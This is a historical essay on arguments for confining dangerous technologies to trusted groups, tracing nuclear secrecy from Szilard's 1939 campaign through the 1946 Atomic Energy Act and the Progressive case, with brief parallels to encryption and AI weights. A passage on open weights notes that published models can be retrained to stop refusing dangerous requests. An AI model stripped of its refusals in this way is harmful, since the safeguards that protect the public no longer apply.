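# Arguments for restricting powerful technologies to small trusted groups, from the atomic bomb to the early AGI laboratories

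## What it means to keep a technology in trusted hands

Several times since 1939, people who feared a new technology have argued that only a small group should hold it. Physicists and officials said so about the atomic bomb. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, took a similar view of strong encryption. The founders of some of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) laboratories later made the same kind of case for building AGI themselves. Each time, others with comparable expertise answered that openness was safer or that secrecy could not last.

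In this debate, a trusted group is the set of people, firms or states that may hold a technology while others may not. It can be as small as an inventor and a few admirals, or as large as a military alliance. "Trusted" is the supporters' view of the group, which outsiders have often seen as a monopoly. A holder that keeps a dangerous technology on behalf of others is a custodian. The international atomic authority in the American proposals of 1946 would have been one.

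Most of these technologies are dual use, meaning that they have both peaceful and harmful uses. A reactor that supplies a city with electricity also produces plutonium, and a cipher that protects a bank transfer can also protect a kidnapper's messages. A ban would sacrifice the peaceful uses, which is a large part of why people have looked for a suitable group to hold these technologies instead.

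### Five things that can be withheld

A government or firm that wants to restrict a technology has to decide what to hold back. It can withhold knowledge, materials, machines, the finished product, or the use of a service.

Of these, knowledge is the hardest to take back once it is out. In November 1940 the physicist Patrick Blackett, a scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Supply, sent the Royal Society four short papers on uranium fission that he said wartime secrecy had kept from publication. The Society brought them to light in 2007, according to The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007). By then, keeping them secret had served no purpose for decades, because other physicists had worked out and published the basic science.

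Materials are easier to count and guard than knowledge. States that sell nuclear fuel can refuse buyers who will not accept inspectors, and a buyer who understands bomb physics perfectly still cannot make a bomb without uranium or plutonium. States can also try to restrict machines, and Britain spent well over a century trying to keep its textile machinery from going abroad. Restrictions can cover the finished product too. The nuclear-armed states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised not to give their bombs to anyone else.

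The last arrangement, withholding a service, is common in artificial intelligence. The developer runs a model on its own computers and customers send it requests over the internet, so the developer can refuse a customer or close an existing account. A seller of machines or a publisher of research cannot withdraw access from someone who already has it.

A holder can release one of the five and keep another. China sold silk to the West for centuries while keeping the silkworms and the method at home. In practice, it matters most whether the technology has a control point, which is a scarce material, machine or skill that all its makers need. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose policing advanced computer chips much as inspectors police bomb material, because a few suppliers dominate the chip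 trade and because chips, unlike ideas, are physical objects.

### The argument in five premises

Advocates of restriction have rarely written out their whole argument. Reconstructed, it concludes that a particular group should hold the technology and deny it to others, and it rests on five premises:

1. Misuse or accident by some holders would be disastrous.
2. Someone will build the thing anyway.
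3. A group can keep it from others.
4. That group will use it better than a wider set of holders would.
5. The harm that restriction prevents outweighs the cost of restriction.

The conclusion depends on all the premises. Without premise 1, the technology is an ordinary invention, and there is no more reason to confine it than to confine the sewing machine. The role of premise 2 is less obvious. If nobody else were going to build the technology, the sensible response to a possible disaster would be for the trusted group not to build it either.

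If premise 3 is false, restriction binds only the people who obey it, and the group bears the burden of secrecy while its rivals catch up. Premise 4 justifies the word "trusted". It requires only that the group be better than the alternative, not that it be good. If it is false, shutting others out leaves the danger unchanged, or makes it worse because no one is left who is strong enough to restrain the group. A reader could grant all of this and still object that secrecy slows useful research and shuts out people who would have done no harm. Premise 5 is needed to answer that objection, and it is probably the hardest premise to gather evidence for, since a disaster that restriction prevented leaves no record.

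Premises 2 and 3 are in some tension, because if outsiders can build the technology, no group can keep it from them for ever. Advocates usually respond with a weaker claim, that the group need only stay ahead long enough to win a war, negotiate a treaty or make the technology safe. This claim is more believable, but it requires advocates to estimate how many years the lead will last and plan how to use that time.

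Premise 1 also applies to the group itself. A careful holder can have an accident or become careless over time.

### Two cases from before the atom

In March 1812 Thomas Cochrane, a British naval officer who later became Earl of Dundonald, gave the Prince Regent a secret plan for destroying French fleets and forts. According to HistoryNet, the plan used old hulks packed with powder and shells to act as enormous mortars, and "stink vessels" that would burn charcoal and sulphur upwind of a fort until the gas drove out the defenders. A committee of five, including the Duke of York and two admirals, examined the scheme. By Dundonald's own account, which The Spectator summarised in 1860 when reviewing his autobiography, they judged it irresistible but warned that disclosure could endanger Britain's colonies. The biographical sketch *Thomas Cochrane Earl of Dundonald* gives the verdict as "effective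 but inhuman". Dundonald turned down an offer to try the plan on a small scale at Toulon, since a small attack would teach the French how to mount a large one. A second commission, in 1846, would not risk even experiments and thought the method contrary to civilised warfare. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that during the Crimean War the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, told the Commons that Michael Faraday and other scientists had the plan before them, and asked what good could come of discussing it. Sevastopol fell before anyone used it. The details stayed secret until 1908, when Palmerston's correspondence appeared in print. This long secrecy supports premise 3, but it owed much to Dundonald's character, and it was never tested by use of the weapon in battle. He kept his promise of silence even after his own country had imprisoned and dismissed him, and through about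 ten years as an admiral for Chile, Peru, Brazil and Greece. The committees behaved as if premise 2 were false and the weapon could go unused, but The Spectator's reviewer doubted that other nations would be so forbearing and wondered whether the French already knew.

Britain's ban on exporting machinery lasted longer and worked less well. Its purpose was commercial, so it is evidence about whether a holder can keep a technology from spreading, and with what side effects, but not about whether restriction prevents disaster. Parliament began in the 1690s with the machines that knitted silk stockings, later added other textile machinery, and until 1824 also forbade skilled artisans to emigrate. When William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, moved the repeal bill in August 1843, he conceded that the monopoly had seemed to hold for some time, according to Hansard. By then exporters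 were shipping machines in pieces. Customs officers could seize only the parts they found, which were worthless alone, and the owners could buy them back for a nominal sum and send them out again. A customs official had called the law ineffective in 1824 and still thought so in 1841. Gladstone also blamed the ban for creating a competitor in Belgium, whose machinery exports had risen from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although he allowed that 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. In an earlier debate, which appears in Hansard's *exportation of machinery*, a speaker passed on complaints that foreigners were in Manchester hiring artisans to build the banned machines abroad. Gladstone also disliked the Board of Trade's power to license exceptions, because some applicants thought they needed a "trusty friend" to manage the matter for them. He was arguing for his own bill, but *Damming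 the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) reached a similar view of enforcement from the Board's own records, finding that the policy grew contradictory and unworkable despite the officials' ingenuity. Parliament repealed the ban in 1843.

### How the three technologies work

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy, along with two or three more neutrons that can split further nuclei. If each fission causes an average of k more, a single fission leads to kⁿ fissions in the nth generation. At k = 1 the reaction runs steadily, as in a power station. At k = 2 it can split a kilogram of uranium in about eighty generations, which take roughly a millionth of a second in a bomb.

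Natural uranium cannot explode in this way because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs too many of the neutrons. A bomb-maker has two ways round this. The first is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, typically to around 90 per cent for weapons. The two forms are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by little more than 1 per cent, so separating them takes an enormous plant or many precisely built centrifuges.

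The alternative is plutonium-239, which also sustains an explosive chain reaction. It forms in a reactor when some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and then undergoes two radioactive decays. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it from used fuel, but they need a reactor and then a heavily shielded plant. Either route requires costly industrial equipment as well as physics, so governments still have something to guard after the physics has become public.

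Encryption has no such bottleneck. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and an n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so every added bit doubles the work of an eavesdropper who tries them all. At a billion guesses a second, a complete search takes about 18 minutes for a 40-bit key, a little over two years for 56 bits, and around 10²² years for 128 bits. Whoever sets the maximum length of a key can therefore decide, at least roughly, who will be able to break it. (A badly designed cipher may have a flaw that lets an attacker skip the search altogether, whatever the length.)

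In older encryption systems, the sender and receiver shared one key and had to exchange it secretly beforehand, which was practical for armies and embassies with couriers but not for two strangers. Public-key cryptography removes the need for this exchange. Each user has a pair of mathematically linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key will decrypt it. RSA, the best-known early system, protects messages because multiplying two very large prime numbers is easy, but nobody has found a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. A competent programmer can write a working version in a few lines of code, so knowing how the encryption works is almost the same as having the finished product.

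AGI means a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Researchers have no agreed test for it, and definitions vary. Hatz defines it as AI with human-level cognitive abilities, and superintelligence as AI that surpasses them. Today's models consist largely of weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the model performs well. Training a leading model requires thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of money. Running the trained model costs far less, and its weights are just a computer file.

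A developer that keeps this file private can sell access to the model as a service. If the developer publishes the file, which is called releasing open weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it not to refuse dangerous requests. Nobody can recall the copies. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues support controls on chips but warn that releasing weights could undermine those controls, a risk with no direct nuclear parallel. They add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Hatz also cites other critics who object more broadly to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, because AI has uses throughout the economy and private companies do most of the work, whereas states built the bomb.

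### Timeline, 1939 to 2026

- 1939: Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, urged his colleagues to keep fission results out of print.
- 1945: The United States tested an atomic bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.
- 1946: Congress created Restricted Data, the legal category that makes information on nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists.
- 1946: Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations.
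- 1949: The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.
- 1954: Congress revised the atomic energy law to admit private firms to nuclear power.
- 1957: Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear materials.
- 1968: States began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- 1976: Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography.
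- 1981: An American study group recommended voluntary prepublication review, under which cryptographers would show their papers to the NSA first.
- 1993: The Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a form of key escrow in which federal agencies would store copies of users' keys.
- 2000: The United States lifted most of its limits on exporting commercial encryption.
- 2015: OpenAI's founders announced a laboratory that would pursue AI for the benefit of humanity.
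- 2019: OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 by staged release, with weaker versions first.
- 2023: The weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which the company had offered only to approved researchers, leaked online.
- 2026: Some developers publish their weights, while others practise trusted access and limit their most dangerous functions to vetted users.

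## The case for national secrecy over the atom, 1939 to 1954

Physicists were the first to argue for secrecy about nuclear physics, before any government had shown much interest. Leo Szilard began worrying about it in 1933, when he arrived in England as a refugee from the Nazis and wondered whether one nuclear reaction might set off others. He patented the idea the next year and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Britain's leading scientists were unenthusiastic, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based on Szilard's papers and on interviews with the physicists involved. They suspected that he wanted money from the patent, they disliked secrecy on principle, and they thought his chain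 reaction would not work. They were right about the chain reaction, since nobody had yet discovered fission and the mechanisms Szilard had in mind were unworkable.

### Szilard's appeal and the answer from Paris

News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who had moved there, took his worry about a chain reaction to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

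On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris he believed was working on the same problem. According to Weart, the letter explained that a cable might follow in some weeks, and that perhaps someone should take steps to prevent publication. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered the letter as a firmer proposal that physicists in England, France and America should discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. No cable came. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his own fission experiments, but did not ask for secrecy. The French concluded that Szilard had probably dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

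The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They finished writing their papers on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing.

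A campaign to delay publication followed. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled his friend Hans Halban in Joliot-Curie's group. He also cabled the physicist Patrick Blackett in Britain to ask whether *Nature* and the Royal Society's *Proceedings* could help. Under the plan, authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would hold them while manuscripts circulated among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Blackett and a rival American group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr went along too, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

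Joliot-Curie refused, partly because he believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His group also hoped to develop nuclear power, and feared that they would struggle to raise money for it if others published first. They doubted that every laboratory would obey an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. (Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them.) They also doubted that papers circulating privately in four countries could be kept from the Germans and Soviets. Like Fermi, they thought a bomb was many years off, if it was possible at all.

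An American news service made things worse by wrongly reporting that the Carnegie group had already found the neutrons that matter for a chain reaction, so the French thought the secret was out. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official 1945 account, attributed the French refusal mainly to a single published letter, an explanation that leaves out most of this history. In any case, Badash (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that the prospect of an immensely destructive bomb was common knowledge in 1939.

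The French published their estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany three scientists wrote to two ministries. Szilard's plan to withhold such results had needed every capable laboratory to join, because a single publication would give the result to everybody. He could not compel laboratories to stay silent or compensate those that stood to lose by it.

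### Censorship by committee

Szilard had failed to stop physicists from publishing their results, but those in France, Britain and Germany stopped when war broke out in September 1939. The Americans, who were still neutral, carried on. Lew Kowarski, a member of the Paris group, recalled in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II* that before the war his team and Fermi's had engaged in "collaboration by publication", each using the other's printed results.

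Szilard asked for help from the government's small uranium committee, which President Roosevelt had set up after receiving a letter from Albert Einstein that Szilard had helped arrange. He suggested paying young physicists extra, since scientists without a reputation give up more by not publishing. The committee did nothing. In April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested to him that the scientists censor themselves.

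Physicists withheld their work piecemeal at first. Szilard held back his own paper on how a reactor might work. He persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back another, which predicted that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new fissionable element, now called plutonium. Then on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of that process without recognizing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

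Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his seat on a National Research Council committee to propose a system of prepublication review for papers on fission. Journal editors would send the papers to Breit's subcommittee, which would clear the harmless ones and circulate the others to a few researchers. Journals would eventually print the withheld papers with their original dates. Within weeks the subcommittee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement. Breit's plan succeeded where the 1939 plan had failed partly because it had to win over only one country's journals, and partly because France was falling. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

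McMillan and Abelson's Berkeley letter did reach Germany. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, describe how Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Werner Heisenberg, had been considering element 93 as an explosive. It decays too quickly for that, but he learned from the letter that it turns into a long-lived element 94. The Germans therefore had the main clue to plutonium in the summer of 1940, but they did very little with it.

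### The graphite measurement

The best-known claim that this early secrecy was valuable concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium-235. Heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, works well but was very scarce. Graphite was easier to get, but it is useful only if it absorbs very few neutrons. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured the absorption and found it low enough. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the number. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side.

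Weart suggested that withholding the American measurement of carbon's neutron absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and committed to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. Physicists at the time inferred absorption from the distance L that neutrons diffused through a block of graphite, using the formula

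σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where σₐ is the absorption cross section (the effective target area that a nucleus presents for absorbing a neutron), σₛ is the corresponding figure for scattering, and N is the number of atoms in a given volume. Both sides used about 4 barns for σₛ, the barn being the standard unit of nuclear target area. The modern figure is 4.93, so both overestimated absorption by roughly a fifth. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity and got 9.2 thousandths of a barn. Corrected, their result is 7.7. A German colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8, so the corrected value would have left almost no margin.

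The problem was boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Park and colleagues put the impurities in the German graphite at the equivalent of 6.6 parts per million of boron. The least pure American graphite they compared had 3.4, and the grade made specially for Fermi's first reactor had 1.4. Most of the improvement came from an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of every kind of coke. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen did detect the boron within months of Bothe's test, and a German Army review of February 1942 mentioned it but judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce.

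Before Fermi's measurement, Heisenberg had also predicted that pure carbon would absorb 3 thousandths of a barn, the same value Fermi obtained and withheld. Publishing it might have encouraged the Germans to look harder for clean carbon, but it would not have given them the coke they needed. Popp and colleagues agree that Bothe measured correctly, but they date the choice of heavy water to May 1940, before the experiment they say it was based on, and this inconsistency needs to be resolved. On the main point, though, the newer work seems more convincing than Weart's suggestion because it explains what the Germans could have done with the number.

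### How much credit Szilard deserves

In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published a case study by the researcher Katja Grace on whether Szilard had foreseen a dangerous technology and successfully reduced its risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and includes a warning that nobody had separately vetted them. Grace found that Szilard's predictions were good, but that his patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. She judged his campaign against publication more successful and concluded that it probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. It may not have made much difference, however, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

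Historians broadly support that last judgement. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* reports the standard view that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project because its officials and scientists did not think a bomb could be ready in time for the war. Popp and colleagues go further and argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, only a study of nuclear energy. If so, MIRI's summary goes too far in blaming Joliot-Curie's publication for setting off weapons programmes in several countries, since in Germany it led only to research.

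Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in a 2014 interview (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*) that he thought Szilard's most important contribution was institutional. Szilard's 1939 campaign failed, but it got physicists used to thinking about security and led to a review system that the government later took over.

### The Manhattan Project's system

Wellerstein describes how control over atomic secrecy shifted gradually between 1939 and 1943. Individual physicists censored themselves at first, then the journals did so collectively, then civilian officials under the engineer Vannevar Bush ran the system, and finally the Army did. The people who set up the early stages thought these measures were temporary, and even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war.

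The Army took charge in 1942 and gave the project to General Leslie Groves, who divided information into compartments. Each worker learned only what the job required, so a spy or a careless talker could give away only a small part of the project. Most workers did not know what they were making. The Army also investigated people before clearing them for secret work, with stricter checks for more sensitive jobs, and its guards used coloured badges to tell who could enter which area. These measures let the Army run an enormous project in secret. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate by Wellerstein that some 485,000 people, about one American in 250, had worked on it by August 1945.

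Keeping workers ignorant could be dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing enriched material in ways that risked an accidental chain reaction, because nobody had told them what it was for or that water made it more hazardous. He had to go there to explain. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, J. Robert Oppenheimer insisted on a regular colloquium where the scientific staff could discuss the whole problem. Groves disliked the colloquium but allowed it.

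It is hard to say whether the secrecy system achieved its main purpose of keeping the Germans from learning of the project. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found almost nothing published on the question. He pointed out that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that secrecy worked, because German officials might have received reports and disbelieved them. Popp and colleagues think that German intelligence had no idea of the project's size and no great desire to find out. Soviet intelligence, by contrast, wanted to learn about the project and had well-placed agents.

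Secrecy also required rules for sharing information with allies. British scientists had done much of the early work, and a 1941 British report convinced Bush that a bomb was practicable. By early 1943, however, the Americans were withholding information from the British. Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute at Quebec in August 1943 with an agreement that made Britain a full member of the trusted group, although the United States owned the production plants. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent, and not to pass information to third parties except by agreement. A joint committee in Washington would oversee the work. Scientists working on the same part of the problem could exchange information fully, but the large production plants were subject to separate arrangements. Churchill also let the American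 president decide what commercial benefit Britain could have from nuclear energy after the war.

### Buying the world's uranium

Groves did not think secrecy alone would keep the bomb in American hands, so he also tried to control the supply of uranium, which any bomb maker needs. In 1944 the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust to find and buy uranium outside their own territory, along with thorium, a metal that a reactor can also turn into bomb material. Groves chaired the trust and had geologists search the literature and sites around the world for deposits.

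The most important source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Its best ore contained up to 65 per cent uranium oxide, while many other mines worked ore with less than 1 per cent. That September the Belgian government in exile agreed to give Britain and the United States first claim on the Congo's uranium for years to come. By the end of the war the Trust controlled nearly all the known rich ore outside the Soviet Union's reach.

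The plan to monopolise uranium ore was flawed because uranium is about as common in the earth's crust as tin. Only ore rich enough to mine at a normal price is rare, and a government that wants a bomb badly enough can ignore the price. The Soviet Union worked poor deposits in Central Asia and took over mines in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany, where prisoners and conscripts did much of the labour. The ore monopoly may have caused some delay, but it could not stop a rival that had a large territory and did not need to make a profit.

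### Groves's case for a lasting monopoly

Groves made his argument in public after the war. On 28 November, he told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that the United States should go on making bombs "under complete governmental control" until a workable international policy existed, according to Time's *The Atomic Age*. He put the cost at $500 million a year. He said a workable policy would require inspectors who could go into every man's house and generally nose into everyone's business throughout the world.

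A promise not to build bombs is worth little unless other countries can check it, and no great power had ever accepted inspections as intrusive as that would require. Until they did, some country would have the bomb first, and Groves thought it should be one whose intentions he trusted. He also did not think that letting scientists talk would help, because the difficulty was in the factories. The figures that Popp and colleagues collect support him. Oak Ridge cost about $1.2 billion and at the end of the war was using nearly 1 per cent of all the electricity generated in the United States. The contractor for the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, hired over 94,000 people to keep an average of 22,500 at work. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb during the war even if it had tried. A rival would need similar plants, precise machinery that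 few countries could make, and ore that the Trust was buying up.

A rival could end the American monopoly by hard work, so the United States could make it permanent only if it was ready to stop the rival by force. Groves accepted this. In a paper of January 1946, he wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. Few of his superiors wanted to say this in public.

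The length of the American head start therefore mattered in practice. Historians usually report that Groves expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty years to match the United States, though his figure varied. Bush and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, had told the Secretary of War in September 1944 that a country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years, and that a lucky discovery might put another country ahead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

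Groves looked at what his project had built and at what he took to be the backwardness of Soviet industry, while Bush and Conant gave more weight to science and to the knowledge that a bomb could work. Groves's project was also a poor guide to what a later country would have to spend, because it had funded several methods at once without knowing which would succeed. Hanford cost about $390 million, less than a fifth of the project's $2 billion total, and by the end of 1945 it could make enough plutonium for a bomb about every ten days. A country that knew this could build the reactors first and leave the enormous enrichment plants for later, as the Soviet Union did.

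Neither estimate rested on much information about Soviet work. In a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Houghton describes an effort that had considerable success against Germany but then failed at collecting, analyzing and disseminating information about the Soviet Union.

Bush drew the opposite conclusion from Groves about policy. In the September 1945 letter to President Truman that Wellerstein quoted to Grace, he accepted that the manufacturing details were a real secret and did not propose to give them away. But he wrote that the United States could not keep the underlying science from Russia without also keeping it from most American scientists, and that Russia would probably gain more than America from a contest of closed laboratories and spies. He also doubted that the monopoly gave the United States much leverage in negotiations, because he thought the bomb could not be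 used and that everyone knew this.

### The Smyth Report

The government had already had to decide which facts to release. In 1944 Groves commissioned Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project, to write an account of it to be published once the bomb became public knowledge. The Army issued it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, followed written rules on what to release. A fact had to be safe, and it had to either help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. They counted it as safe if competent scientists already knew it or could work it out, if it had no real bearing on making bombs, or if a small team in a good college laboratory could discover it within about a year. This test measured how much time secrecy would gain. It let through a great deal of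 physics and kept out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, including the method of implosion, which uses explosives to crush a ball of plutonium until it detonates.

Groves wanted the Smyth Report partly because thousands of scientists were about to go home and talk, and it would show them how much they could say. His foreword warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without authority would face severe penalties. Smyth's preface gave a more democratic reason, that citizens needed the facts to decide what to do about the bomb.

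Critics thought the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, gave too much away. It described the main routes to bomb material and confirmed that they worked, and a Russian translation was in print within months. Its defenders replied that Hiroshima had already revealed the biggest secret, that a bomb was possible. The report surely saved Soviet physicists some time, but it is hard to say how much, because they already had better information from Soviet agents.

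### Secret from birth

Wartime secrecy rested on emergency powers and the Army's authority, and Congress had to decide what should replace them. The War Department's first bill, which Groves supported, proposed heavy penalties for security breaches and would have allowed military officers to run the programme. Scientists lobbied hard against it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Senate committee on atomic energy, offered a bill that gave control to civilians and contained a section on the "dissemination" of information. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke early in 1946. When the Atomic Energy Act passed that summer, the section dealt with the "control" of information instead.

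The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the country's fissionable material and the plants that made it. It also created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, or the use of that material to produce power. The category excluded only data that the Commission had decided could be published without harming national security.

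Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information on the subjects it covered was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and it stayed secret until an official released it. This approach is known as "born secret", though the phrase appears nowhere in the Act. Ordinary military information, by contrast, becomes secret only when an official decides that disclosing it would do harm and classifies it. On its face, the Act's definition covers even a bomb design worked out by a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Offenders faced long prison terms, and a jury could recommend death for someone who disclosed the data with intent to injure the United States.

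Advocates of automatic secrecy can point out that a dangerous idea may spread worldwide before an official can classify it. But the rule also lets the holder of the secret decide what others may say about it. In 1950 *Scientific American* was about to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Commission demanded cuts, and its officers supervised the burning of some 3,000 copies that had already been printed. Bethe and the editor maintained that the deleted passages contained nothing new to the public.

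The Act also stopped the exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards existed. This shut out Britain, whose partnership under the Quebec Agreement was so secret that many legislators who voted for the Act did not know the partnership existed.

By 1954 the United States had lost its monopoly on the bomb, and American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. The new Atomic Energy Act let private firms own reactors under licence and let the Commission give cleared firms the Restricted Data they needed. It also permitted cooperation with other countries on civilian nuclear power, and let the government tell allies some facts about weapons, such as their size and effects, for planning a common defence. The Act required the Commission to keep reviewing its secrets and to release those that posed no "undue risk".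 But information on weapons was still secret from the moment it was created, and people still needed the Commission's clearance to see it. Oppenheimer had lost his clearance two months before the Act became law.

### The Progressive case

The courts did not have to consider the rule directly until 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, set out to show that secrecy about the hydrogen bomb was stifling public debate without protecting anyone. He read encyclopaedias and published articles, toured weapons plants and interviewed people in the industry, all without a security clearance or access to classified papers. These sources were enough for him to work out the weapon's main principle, that radiation from an exploding fission bomb can compress a separate charge of fusion fuel before it ignites. *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin,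 planned to print his account.

A draft reached the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's secrets. Officials said about a fifth of the text was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government went to court to stop publication.

Government lawyers argued that it made no difference where Morland had found his material, because putting public facts together could produce a secret. The magazine replied that the government could not own an idea which a layman had assembled from open sources, and that the Constitution's protection of the press forbade banning publication in advance. Bethe, whose own article the Commission had cut in 1950, gave evidence for the government. Judge Robert Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster, though he did not consider it a recipe, since a bomb would still need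 a large industrial effort. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war. In March he granted a preliminary injunction.

A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a report with detailed weapons data on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where it had ended up after officials declassified it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons, described much of the same design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

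An appeals court heard arguments only days before the letter came out, then dismissed the appeal without ruling on the law. No higher court has since decided whether the government may ban private citizens from publishing nuclear information they worked out themselves.

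## The case for an international custodian of atomic energy

General Groves wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep the bomb to themselves until the rest of the world accepted intrusive inspection. Other American officials and scientists agreed that most countries should not run dangerous atomic plants, but they doubted that any one country could hold a monopoly for long. In early 1946, they proposed that an international body own the plants and the ore that fed them.

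Governments had already committed themselves to some form of international control. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no single nation could have a monopoly of them. In January 1946 the United Nations, with Soviet agreement, set up an Atomic Energy Commission to study control. The Americans needed a plan to present to it, so Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, with Groves, Bush and Conant as members. The committee gave the detailed work to a group of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that ran dams and power stations. Three of the others were company executives and the fourth was Oppenheimer, who taught his colleagues the science and wrote most of the text,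 as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

The consultants finished their report in under eight weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, offered their plan as "a place to begin". The State Department published it on 28 March as a basis for discussion.

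### Why inspection would not be enough

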